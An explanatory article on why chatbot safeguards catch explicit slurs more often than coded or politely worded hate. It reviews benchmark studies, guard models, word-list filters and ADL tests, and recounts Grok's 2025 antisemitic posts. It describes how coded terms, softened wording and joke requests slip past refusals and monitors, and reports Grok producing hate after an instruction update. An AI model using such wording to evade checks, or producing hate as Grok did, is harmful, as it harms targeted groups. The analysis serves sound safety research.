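# Why chatbot safeguards catch explicit slurs more often than coded or softened hate speech

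## Explicit, coded and softened hate, and where a chatbot checks for it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Companies use safeguards, including training and separate filters, to stop their chatbots from producing hate speech. Chatbots usually refuse a request that contains a slur, but they more often answer one that expresses the same hostility through a code word, a polite phrase or a stereotype. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave matching prompts to ten models and judged 16.70% of the answers harmful when the prompt contained a coded term, compared with 3.83% when it contained an openly offensive one. The reasons differ between safeguards, and explaining them requires distinctions that the phrase "offensive language" obscures.

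### Hate speech, slurs, profanity and stereotypes

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* offers a working definition of it as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. This definition is broader than the incitement to discrimination or violence that international law prohibits, but it excludes attacks on states, public officials and the tenets of a faith.

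*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research, platform rules, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. Almost all the definitions share four: a form of communication, a target, malevolent content, and a link between the attack and characteristics attributed to the target's group. Without that link, the language is merely offensive. Mentioning that hate can be implicit is optional, so two developers can each follow a respectable definition and disagree about whether a polite insinuation is hate speech.

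A slur is a single word. *Slurs* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook of the philosophy of language, describes slurs as conventionally pejorative words that refer to social groups and convey a negative attitude toward their members. Muehlebach (2021) contrasts them with words like "jerk", which target a person's individual traits or actions. Nor does a slur need an offended listener: as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out, it derogates the group even when every hearer approves. (Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur to express pride or closeness, so even the word itself does not settle the matter.)

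Profanity is different from hate speech. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "goddam", which scores high on a list of taboo words but is not a slur. Some safeguards make this distinction. One NVIDIA guard model, a separate model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe, lists identity hate and profanity as separate categories of forbidden content.

A stereotype is a trait attributed to people because of the group they belong to. It can be expressed without offensive words or open hostility. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of how to answer hate speech, therefore labels hate and stereotypes separately, marking each as explicit or implicit. A message can be openly abusive but leave its underlying stereotype unstated, or it can state a stereotype outright in a calm tone.

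*SMARTER* (2025), which gathers label definitions from several datasets, follows the usual division of hate into explicit and implicit. Explicit hate expresses hatred or prejudice openly, while implicit hate disparages people through coded or indirect language. The second definition groups coded and indirect language together, although they work quite differently.

### One message in three wordings

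Suppose a resident doesn't want Orvans, an invented people, as neighbours because the resident believes they never pay their share. The explicit version of this view might be "Orvans are spongers. Don't let them move in here." Replacing the group's name with a slur would make the message harsher, but it is already explicit.

Suppose hostile residents regularly call Orvans "Tuesday guests", and one of them writes, "We don't need any more Tuesday guests round here." A reader who didn't know the term would think the remark was about dinner parties.

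The softened version uses no code words: "Perhaps Orvan families would feel more at home somewhere that expects less of its residents." All three sentences convey the same stereotype and the same wish to keep people out, but only the explicit one states them.

A reader who doesn't know the convention behind the coded sentence can't work out its meaning from the sentence alone. The softened sentence requires no such knowledge, because a reader can infer the insult by asking why Orvans in particular should prefer a place that expects less.

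Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, describe how a coded term, or dogwhistle, reaches two audiences at once. The speaker sends a message and also signals an identity. The in-group picks up both and recovers the hidden meaning, while everyone else takes the words literally, which gives the speaker an excuse. Their example is "cosmopolitan", which means worldly to most people and Jewish to some antisemitic ones. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty of detection, because people also use the same words in their ordinary sense and only context separates the two.

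Coded hate and hate that readers must infer overlap somewhat. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts implicit hate into six devices: irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation and idiom. Understanding abbreviation and argot mostly takes knowledge of a convention, while irony and metaphor mostly take inference. But an ironic use can become a convention. One of the paper's examples is a Chinese compliment for beautiful women that people used ironically and that now circulates widely as a misogynistic label. Outsiders can also sometimes infer what a coded term means. Mendelsohn and colleagues find that many coded terms draw on an existing stereotype about the group, which gives an outsider some chance of guessing the meaning, while others are arbitrary substitutions that an outsider could not guess.

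Softened wording is also easy to mistake for a milder message. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) defines explicitness as how directly a request's wording states its aim, whether or not that aim is harmful. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests, not all of them hateful, at three levels, with the aim implied, stated plainly or stated bluntly. Language models and human annotators both checked that the request itself stayed the same across levels. The definition also fits the case of the Orvans, since a person can ask for a hateful leaflet in a roundabout way.

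### From the training data to the finished answer

Suppose the resident now asks a chatbot, in any of the three wordings, to write a notice urging landlords not to rent to Orvans. Four main safeguards could stop the request, and the earliest was in place long before the resident typed it.

That earliest safeguard filters the training data. It gives each document a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and the developer drops the documents that fail or score badly. For *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented language model, the developers first converted each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. A small classifier, trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, then turned those numbers into a toxicity score. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. Because this rule removes a fixed share of documents rather than all those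 above a set level of harm, the amount of hate that remains depends on how much there was and how well the scores rank it.

Other developers use word lists, which flag any text containing a listed term. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web. Among the sentences that none of the four flagged, a guard model called MD-Judge put 2,948 under representation and toxicity harms. The audit's human annotators would have kept most of what the guard models flagged, so this figure is not a count of missed hate, but it shows that a filter and a guard model can flag different sentences. Coded terms add a complication, inferred rather than measured, because the pages that teach a model to use a code are often the same pages that would let it recognise the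 code.

Safety training comes next. It adjusts the model using example requests with suitable answers, or human ratings of the model's own answers. The chatbot then responds to the resident's request with text, which may be a refusal, and gives no separate verdict. Karne sorts the responses into complying, refusing and deflecting.

Refusal is unreliable, so developers add guard models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how Llama Guard 4 checks a request. The guard model receives an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation so far, without any answer from the chatbot. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The operator's system can then block an "unsafe" request. Meta's hate category covers content that is hateful toward people because of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion, and content that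 perpetuates negative stereotypes. As written, the rule forbids the softened notice about Orvans as well as the blunt one.

The check on the answer works the same way, except that the guard model also receives the request as context, though it judges only the answer. In principle, this check could catch a coded request that the earlier checks missed, if the request produced an openly hateful notice. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, that seldom happened. Harmful answers to coded prompts were mostly harmful only in the coded sense. The last check therefore tends to face the same problem as the check on the request.

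Some guards give more than a yes or no. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy. Some monitors use the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, instead of the text.

### Scores, thresholds and catches

Most verdicts are based on a score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one of Meta's earlier guard models, explains that the score is the probability the model gives to the first piece of its output, used as the probability of "unsafe". The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops a request that scores 0.6 but lets through one that scores 0.4.

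Invented counts make the measures easier to follow. Imagine that a guard model checks 1,000 requests, of which 100 are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Implicit hate | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 69 | 931 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful requests that the guard flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (60 of 69, or 87%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guard flags (9 of 900, or 1%).

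This guard's recall is 96% for explicit hate and 24% for implicit hate, so the overall recall of 60% doesn't reflect how well it detects either kind. It would score very well on a test set made up mostly of explicit examples.

Lowering the threshold would catch more implicit hate but also flag more harmless requests. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a guard that flags everything has perfect recall. Karne sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations, then keeps it fixed while the wording of the harmful requests changes.

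Precision also depends on how rare hate is. If only 100 of 100,000 requests were hateful, the same guard, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would make 60 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. Its precision would fall from 87% to about 6%.

### Three ways to miss implicit hate

Every miss looks the same from the outside, with no flag and no refusal, but different causes need different fixes. For example, adding a term to a word list doesn't help if the model had already learned what the term means.

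A safeguard that relies on a word list often has nothing to match. "Tuesday guests" is not on the list, and adding it would also flag people who are planning dinner. The softened sentence is even harder to catch because it contains no word that anyone would think of adding.

A language model does not depend on a list, but it may miss a coded meaning. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports a French forum comment that used the name of a European nationality to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explained the comment as a comparison of prices. The study adds that a human annotator who did not know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

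How often this happens depends on the model and on the prompt. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model now several generations old, on terms from their glossary. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined dogwhistles nor hinted that the term had a secret sense, and in 54.3% when the prompt did both. It could therefore produce many of the hidden meanings, but often didn't when asked a plain question. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested models on coded language and ethnic slurs in conflict settings. The best models never failed, while Grok 4 failed in 60% of cases.

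Not all of those failures seem to come from missing knowledge. In one exchange about the Rohingya, Grok 4 included the relevant fact, that Myanmar's government does not recognise the group's name, but then adopted the government's framing. This is closer to the remaining kind of miss, in which the safeguard detects the meaning but lets the content through.

Sometimes that is the operator's policy. Microsoft's *default safety policies* for its hosted OpenAI models grade hateful content as safe, low, medium or high, and by default block only content graded medium or above. Stereotypes and prejudiced views are graded low, so a filter can grade a stereotype as intended and the system will still deliver it. (Text that calls a group inferior is graded medium, so the Orvan notice could fall under either grade.) Meta's rule has no such grades and forbids perpetuating negative stereotypes outright.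 The same sentence could therefore pass Microsoft's filter and violate Meta's rule without either company making a mistake.

Chatbots may also let hate through when they recognise it. Liu and colleagues found that larger models gave harmful answers to coded prompts slightly more often than smaller models of the same family. The rates were 19.75% for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 16.78% for the smaller one, and 15.99% and 15.09% for the larger and smaller Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that the larger models are better at working out the hidden meaning and then answer in line with it. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and they scored the answers without checking whether each model knew each term. A more direct test would be to ask each model, in a separate conversation, what the term means.

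Recognition can also vary in degree. Karne measured an internal signal of harmfulness in a chatbot and in a guard model. It weakened in both as the wording softened, even though the request stayed the same. The chatbot still understood the softened requests well enough to answer many of them in full.

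## How much more often explicit wording is caught

The figures of 16.70% and 3.83% come from DogBench, a set of test prompts that puts coded and openly offensive terms into the same sentences. This makes it close to a controlled experiment, but it measures harmful answers rather than missed prompts. A chatbot can miss a coded term and still give a harmless answer, or recognise the term and give a harmful one.

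### DogBench: the same template with a different term

Liu and colleagues wrote 50 prompt templates, each with a gap for a noun phrase. They filled the gap with coded terms from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues to make 11,150 prompts, and with terms from HurtLex, a list of offensive words, to make 5,900 more. The two sets therefore ask for the same things in the same sentences. They don't express the same views, because the terms match only in the kinds of group they target, such as racial or religious groups. (Tests that hold the request itself fixed and change only its explicitness avoid this problem.)

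Some templates ask for role play, such as a speech, and others ask for an opinion, humour or a story. Each template also asks the model to favour whatever the term names, to oppose it, or to do neither. Ten models answered the prompts, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other eight are open models, which anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers. Developers have since released newer models than the ten tested, so the rates describe an earlier generation.

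| Model | Harmful answers, coded terms | Harmful answers, offensive terms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.59% | 7.90% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.93% | 4.17% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.75% | 4.37% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.44% | 3.43% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.78% | 5.80% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.99% | 3.72% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.17% | 2.06% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.09% | 3.09% | 4.9 |
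| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.69% | 1.54% | 8.2 |
| Phi-4 | 11.76% | 2.53% | 4.6 |

Every model gave harmful answers more often to coded terms than to offensive ones. The ten rates average 17.4% for coded terms and 3.9% for offensive terms, slightly more than the published overall figures. The ratios vary a lot, mostly because the rates for offensive terms are small. GPT-4.1 has one of the largest ratios because it rarely gave a harmful answer to an offensive term, not because it did especially badly with coded ones.

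Liu and colleagues place the two closed models in a lower-risk region overall. That holds for GPT-4.1, but Gemini had a higher rate for coded terms than five of the eight open models.

The larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models did slightly worse than their smaller counterparts with coded terms. With offensive terms, the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen2.5 model still did slightly worse.

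The type of request mattered more. Humour templates produced harmful answers most often, at 21.54% with coded terms and 9.62% with offensive ones, about a twofold gap. For opinions, the rates were 11.75% and 0.90%, about a thirteenfold gap. For role play (17.80% and 2.37%) and stories (14.72% and 1.95%), the rate was about 7.5 times as high with coded terms.

Only 13 of the 50 templates use humour, but they produced roughly two-thirds of the harmful answers to offensive terms. Without them, the overall gap would be about eightfold. Liu and colleagues suggest that models treat a hateful joke as acceptable creative writing. If so, asking for a joke weakens the safeguards that usually catch explicit wording.

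The template's stance also mattered, mainly for coded terms. For these, the rate of harmful answers was 13.50% when the template opposed the term, 15.29% when it was neutral and 21.25% when it favoured the term. For offensive terms, the rates were 3.41%, 3.88% and 4.12%. Liu and colleagues suggest that an offensive term triggers the model's defences whatever the stance, but a coded term often doesn't, so the stance can influence the answer.

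But opposing a term can be more harmful than supporting it. If "cosmopolitan" means Jewish, an editorial against cosmopolitans is antisemitic. Terms like this may account for some of the harmful answers to opposing templates.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The judge used different scoring rules for the two sets. For a coded prompt, it received the answer, the term and its hidden meaning. It could grade the answer as a refusal, harmless, implicitly harmful or explicitly harmful, and either harmful grade counted as a failure. For an offensive term, it did not receive the meaning and had only one harmful grade.

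Liu and colleagues summarise that single grade as "lexically explicit harmful content", but under the judge's full instructions, answers that justify or normalise harmful attitudes associated with the offensive term also count. A calm defence of a prejudice could therefore count as a failure in both sets, whereas going by the summary alone, it would count only if the prompt was coded. Still, only the judge of coded prompts had a hidden meaning to look for.

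Almost all the harmful answers to coded prompts were implicitly harmful in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model with a published breakdown. It refused 24.01% of the coded prompts and answered 59.21% harmlessly. Its answers to another 16.45% were implicitly harmful, and its answers to only 0.33% were explicitly harmful.

If only explicit harm counted, the model's rate for coded prompts would fall from 16.78% to 0.33%, well below its 5.80% for offensive terms. That comparison is unfair in the other direction, since the 5.80% may include some calm endorsements. It would also ignore real harm, because a fluent speech in code can serve its intended audience as well as a crude one.

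For this model, the result ranges from a threefold gap to a reversed one, depending on what counts as harm. No breakdown exists for the other nine models. The fourfold average fairly summarizes how often the judge found harm under its two sets of rules, but it doesn't measure how much more often models let coded hate through. A better comparison would use one set of rules and tell the judge what attitude each term conveys, whether coded or not.

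Another rule may widen the gap. In both sets, an answer that doesn't mention the term counts as harmless unless it contains explicit harm. A model is probably more likely to avoid repeating a slur than an ordinary-sounding phrase. If it wrote the same insinuating paragraph for both prompts but left out the slur, the judge could pass that answer and fail the one containing the ordinary-sounding phrase.

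The choice of terms affects the results in both directions. The coded list includes the names of ordinary positions on tax, welfare and schools. A model can fail just by arguing for one of these positions, because the judge interprets the argument through the hidden meaning. But the list also includes some outright slurs, and models probably refused some of those. Liu and colleagues don't print the list of offensive terms, so readers can't check how well the two sets match.

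Refusal rates would be easier to compare, because a judge can recognise a refusal without knowing a term's hidden meaning. But there is no refusal rate for offensive terms to compare with the 24.01% for coded ones.

People agreed with the judge on 92.6% of 500 randomly chosen answers. This suggests the judge applied its rules much as people would, but it doesn't make the two sets of rules equivalent.

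The results also seem to come from far fewer prompts than the full benchmark contains. Dividing 11,150 prompts by 50 templates gives 223 coded terms. Only one template neutrally asks for an opinion, so each model should have answered it 223 times, and each harmful answer should have raised the rate by about 0.45 percentage points. But every model's rate for that template is 0%, 2.78% or 5.56%, which match zero, one or two harmful answers out of 36. The rates for offensive terms fit 35 terms in the same way.

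If so, each model answered about 1,800 coded prompts and 1,750 offensive ones, enough to tell a 17% rate from a 4% rate on those prompts. But this is a small sample of coded language, so a few unusual terms could shift the rate. Liu and colleagues don't identify a smaller set of terms.

A repeat of the test on Llama 3.1 8B, with temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) reduced to zero, still found a gap for all four types of request. However, the new rates for offensive terms match the original rates for the 70B model to two decimal places in all four types. One set is probably a copying error, so the repeat adds little support.

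### Missing the code or going along with it

The scores don't record whether a model knew a term's hidden meaning, so a model that takes the term literally and writes an enthusiastic speech about it can get the same grade as one that understands it. The effect of stance doesn't show whether a model knew the meaning either, because praise for the term looks harmful to a reader who knows the hidden meaning, even if the model didn't.

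One DogBench template asks the model to explain the term's implicit meaning. The judge scored the answers for harm, but scoring them for accuracy as well could provide the missing check of whether models produced more harmful output with the terms they could explain.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 39.16% of the coded role-play prompts but only 12.71% of the coded stories. Both used the same terms, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the difference. The kind of request must have affected the refusals, perhaps because a speech to supporters looks like propaganda while a story looks like fiction. Some of the harmful stories may therefore contain terms that contributed to refusals in other prompts.

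That is only indirect evidence, because the model may have refused some role-play prompts for reasons unrelated to the term. Most likely, the model fails to recognize the term in some cases and complies despite recognizing it in others, but DogBench doesn't show how often each happens.

### The same hateful messages, politely worded

Softened wording contains no code words to recognize, so it needs a different test. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) gave seven models more than 26,000 hateful messages in English and let them reply, without setting a task. The models, which included Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, are now several generations old. One of them, Mistral, replied both with and without a safety instruction.

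The messages came from CONAN, a less explicit collection, and from another collection with more slurs and insults. The classifier MetaHate BERT labelled the replies as hateful or not. By its count, six of the eight set-ups gave hateful replies more often to CONAN messages. For Llama 2, the rates were 68.17% for CONAN and 34.64% for the other collection. Piot and Parapar argue that slurs make the hate obvious, so models avoid copying the tone, whereas they tend to go along with a less explicit message.

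The researchers' hand labelling only weakly supports that pattern. Annotators read 1,600 replies to messages sampled from those where the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply. Llama 2 again gave hateful replies more often to CONAN messages (80%) than to the more explicit collection (56%). But Vicuna, a model built from Llama 2, showed the opposite, with 4% for CONAN and 58% for the more explicit collection. The other models showed smaller differences or none.

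The classifier was also unreliable for some models. It flagged 21.40% of Gemini's replies to the more explicit collection, while annotators found hate in only 1% of their sample. Most of Gemini's replies in that sample challenged the hateful message, and the classifier may have mistaken some such replies for hate.

The two collections differ in more than explicitness, so Piot and Parapar also ran a closer comparison. They took 100 hateful messages from CONAN and had Llama 2 rewrite them politely under human supervision. Two people checked that each new version was still hateful and kept the original intent.

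The classifier flagged 75% of the original messages but only 17% of the polite versions, although the underlying messages were the same. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting model's style, since the classifier was trained on social media posts, and Piot and Parapar acknowledge that the polite messages may be unlike its training data. Even so, this comparison measures what a filter misses more directly than DogBench does, because it concerns the messages rather than the answers to them.

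The chatbots' replies showed the opposite pattern. The next table gives the percentage that were hateful, as judged by the classifier in the first two columns of figures and by human annotators in the last.

| Model | Original message, classifier | Polite message, classifier | Polite message, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57% | 16% | 26% |
| Mistral | 47% | 10% | 15% |
| Mistral with safety instruction | 35% | 2% | 11% |
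| Llama 3 | 34% | 3% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 8% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 1% | 4% | 6% |

Most models replied with less hate when the message was polite. The classifier exaggerates this drop because it also misses hate in polite replies. For Llama 3, it found hate in 3% of the polite replies, while the annotators found it in 18%. The annotators didn't label the replies to the original versions of the same 100 messages, so the best available comparison mixes the classifier's results with the annotators' labels.

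On that mixed comparison, hateful replies became less common in six of the eight set-ups. They became slightly more common for GPT-4 and Gemini, the two models that started with the lowest rates. With only 100 messages, those increases could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't contradict DogBench, because the tasks differed. DogBench mostly asks models for a piece of writing, and a model that complies may have to adopt the attitude behind the term. Piot and Parapar's models only had to reply to a remark, and polite wording encourages a polite reply.

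A reply without hate also doesn't mean that the model noticed the hate in the message. In the earlier hand-labelled sample, GPT-4 gave no hateful replies to the CONAN messages, but 27% of its replies continued the conversation without objecting. Piot and Parapar don't report how many replies to the polite messages did the same when the models had no extra instructions.

When two models were instructed to respond to hate by challenging it, Llama 2 challenged 99% of the polite messages and Mistral challenged 93%. For a separate sample of unaltered CONAN messages, the figures were 100% and 93%. The instruction seems to have almost removed the effect of wording. It may also have led the models to challenge harmless messages, but the test included none, so a model that objected to everything would have scored just as well.

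### Questions that assume a stereotype

The ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has also tested chatbots. Many of its questions take a stereotype or a conspiracy theory for granted, without using coded or especially polite language.

ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested 17 open models on ten prompts, ten times each. One question assumed a stereotype about Jews and money. Other prompts asked for Holocaust denial or for dangerous information, such as how to obtain untraceable guns. No open model refused a prompt about an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. The Holocaust denial prompt produced harmful content in 14% of cases, and the gun prompt did so in 68%.

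These figures don't show that safeguards would have caught explicit wording more often, because ADL describes no matching prompts with slurs to compare with the stereotype questions. The lack of refusals is also hard to interpret, since a model can answer a question about a conspiracy theory by explaining why the theory is false. ADL argues that models should refuse some questions and answer others in a way that steers the user away from hate.

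The scoring is also a problem because ADL's software searched the answers for keywords and phrases. Its keywords for hate speech included "racist" and "discriminate", which are more likely to appear in an answer that condemns prejudice than in one that calmly repeats a stereotype. A search like this would also miss bias that is visible only across many answers. ADL says people also reviewed answers, but acknowledges that some may still be mislabeled.

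ADL also tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o for comparison. GPT-5 refused 69% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, and its rate of harmful content was 26%, compared with 0%. But OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where an older model might refuse. ADL notes that on one prompt GPT-5 usually addressed the problematic stereotypes in its answer, and concludes that its lower score may not mean its answers were worse.

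A larger index from ADL (2026) covers six models and more than 25,000 chats. The models differed substantially, and Claude performed best. The index divides its material into 37 topics, which helps identify subjects that models handle poorly but does not isolate the effect of wording.

### One derogatory word in two languages

ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) changed the language instead. In March 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about antisemitism and the war in Iran, in both English and Persian. The models were newer than DogBench's and included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All four were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

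One prompt used a derogatory Persian adjective that attributes bad qualities to Jews. When answering in English, Gemini consistently identified the word as antisemitic, but in Persian it mostly treated the prompt as a question about international politics.

Persian speakers know that the word is derogatory, so it is not a code. ADL suggests that its everyday use explains the difference. Persian text contains many examples of people using the word but fewer of people calling it antisemitic, so a model may learn what it means without learning to flag it.

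One of Gemini's Persian answers fits that explanation well. Gemini wrote that people often use the word for negative moral traits, then discussed national interests and strategy. It had clearly detected the insult and carried on, much as Grok did with the Myanmar government's framing of the Rohingya.

ADL again included no separate set of slurs, so this test still does not compare explicit and coded wording. It also gives no rates, because the researchers compared the answers by reading them. They relied largely on machine translation by Gemini, one of the models tested, and a native speaker checked only a sample of the answers. The size of the test is also unclear. ADL counts eight prompts, which would produce 640 answers at ten repeats per model and language, but it reports 800, which would require ten prompts.

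The gap between the languages is therefore plausible but unmeasured. It shows why a word's explicitness can vary, since a chatbot can treat an insult as a slur in one language and as ordinary vocabulary in another, even when speakers of both understand it as an insult.

### Grok's insinuations and its open praise of Hitler

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, used both kinds of wording in public replies to users on X. In one post, it drew attention to the Jewish surname on an account and added a stock phrase implying that Jews are always to blame. According to WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025), neo-Nazis have used that phrase to harass Jewish people online.

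Grok could explain the insinuation, so this failure did not come from an inability to interpret the code. CBS News reported that when users asked about the phrase, Grok described it as a nod to a meme and claimed that people with such surnames kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism.

Other posts were more direct. Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) reports that Grok repeated the stereotype that Jews run Hollywood and denied that this was Nazism. Grok stated the stereotype openly but without a slur. When a user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with Jews, Grok explicitly recommended Hitler, in a reply quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

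Both explicit and coded hate reached the public in this episode, so it is a poor example of a safeguard that stops only the explicit kind. It looks more like a general failure. xAI blamed an update that added outdated instructions to Grok and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, identifies the instructions that it held responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. The second instruction asked for the kind of mirroring that Piot and Parapar saw in their models. It would make a chatbot's reply depend heavily on the wording of the post, so that a hint could invite a hint and an open appeal to hatred could invite an open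 answer.

ABC News' *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content* (2025) reports that X later announced it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. The announcement doesn't explain how the ban works. If it works by checking the finished post, the praise of Hitler would probably be much easier to stop than the remark about a surname, which contained no offensive word.

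## What a word list can and cannot match

A word list, the simplest of the safeguards, catches the terms that somebody has put on it, in any context, and nothing else.

### From text to verdict

A filter whose word list includes "spongers" would block the openly hostile message "Orvans are spongers. Don't let them move in here". The filter first normalises the text, removing differences that shouldn't affect the comparison, such as capital letters and punctuation. It then splits the text into words, compares each one with the list, and finds a match for "spongers". If no word matched, the message would pass.

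A filter that searches for strings of letters instead of whole words will find "sex" in "Essex". One that matches whole words exactly will miss "sponger" if the list has only "spongers". The glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues therefore includes more than 1,000 forms of its 340 coded terms. If a list has entries of more than one word, such as "Tuesday guests", the filter must also compare sequences of words.

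None of these steps accounts for who is speaking or why. The list would block an Orvan tenant's message that said, "Our neighbours call us spongers," but allow the softened suggestion that Orvan families might feel more at home elsewhere.

### Where developers still use lists

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports to find out how developers filter harmful content from training data. According to the reports, developers used word lists or other fixed rules for T5, Falcon and Gemma, and toxicity classifiers for Qwen, OLMo, Yi-Lightning and Gemma. The reports on ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any filtering for harm. With so many gaps, and no reports on the newest models, the survey can't show how common word lists are now.

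Keyword lists are also part of China's official guidance for running chatbots. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025 and includes keywords among the methods for filtering training data and checking what users type. An appendix of reference methods calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. These should include at least 200 on the promotion of ethnic hatred and at least 100 on each of nine kinds of discrimination, so only 1,100 of the 10,000 need to concern hate.

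Researchers also use word lists to count hateful messages. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages from the social network Parler, treated a message as hateful if it contained a term from the Weaponized Word dictionary. To check this rule, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how hateful 500 messages with a match and 500 without were. Messages with a match averaged 2.39, compared with 1.48 for those without, but ratings varied widely within each group and the two groups overlapped considerably. A rule like this can show a broad trend and still misclassify many individual messages.

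### What the C4 list removed

C4, a collection of web text used to train T5, was filtered with a word list. Its creators started with an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and discarded every document that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filtering.

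By their counts, the list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a single match removes a whole document and a long document has more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

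The list also removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so it may have misclassified some web pages, but the difference is large. Part of it may come from reclaimed slurs, which Dodge and colleagues give as an example of words whose offensiveness depends on the speaker.

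One study of C4, a dataset of web text, recommends against using word lists to filter such text. Its evidence is mainly about harmless text that the list removed. The study also points out that people can express hate without using any listed word, but it didn't measure how much hate remained in C4.

A list with more terms for hate can flag harmless text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the C4 list and a list derived from Hatebase, a database of hate terms, on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people by name. The C4 list mostly matched sexual words. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase-derived list included "slave", "married to" and "of white". A filter with those entries would flag a wedding announcement or a recipe that calls for a cup of white sugar.

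### Why adding coded terms doesn't work

Adding a missed code to a word list usually fails because the list then also blocks harmless uses of the same words. Suppose, for illustration, that people use a slur 1,000 times, 900 of them hatefully, and an ordinary phrase 100,000 times, 1,000 of them hatefully. A filter that blocked both would stop 100 harmless uses of the slur and 99,000 harmless uses of the phrase.

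| Illustrative numbers | Slur | Ordinary phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uses, all blocked | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Hateful uses | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Harmless uses | 100 | 99,000 | 99,100 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 90% | 1% | 1.9% |

With only the slur on the list, the filter catches 900 of the 1,900 hateful uses, or 47%. Adding the phrase raises that to 100%, but the filter now blocks 99,100 harmless messages instead of 100. The phrase has more hateful uses than the slur, but its ordinary uses outnumber its hateful ones 99 to one.

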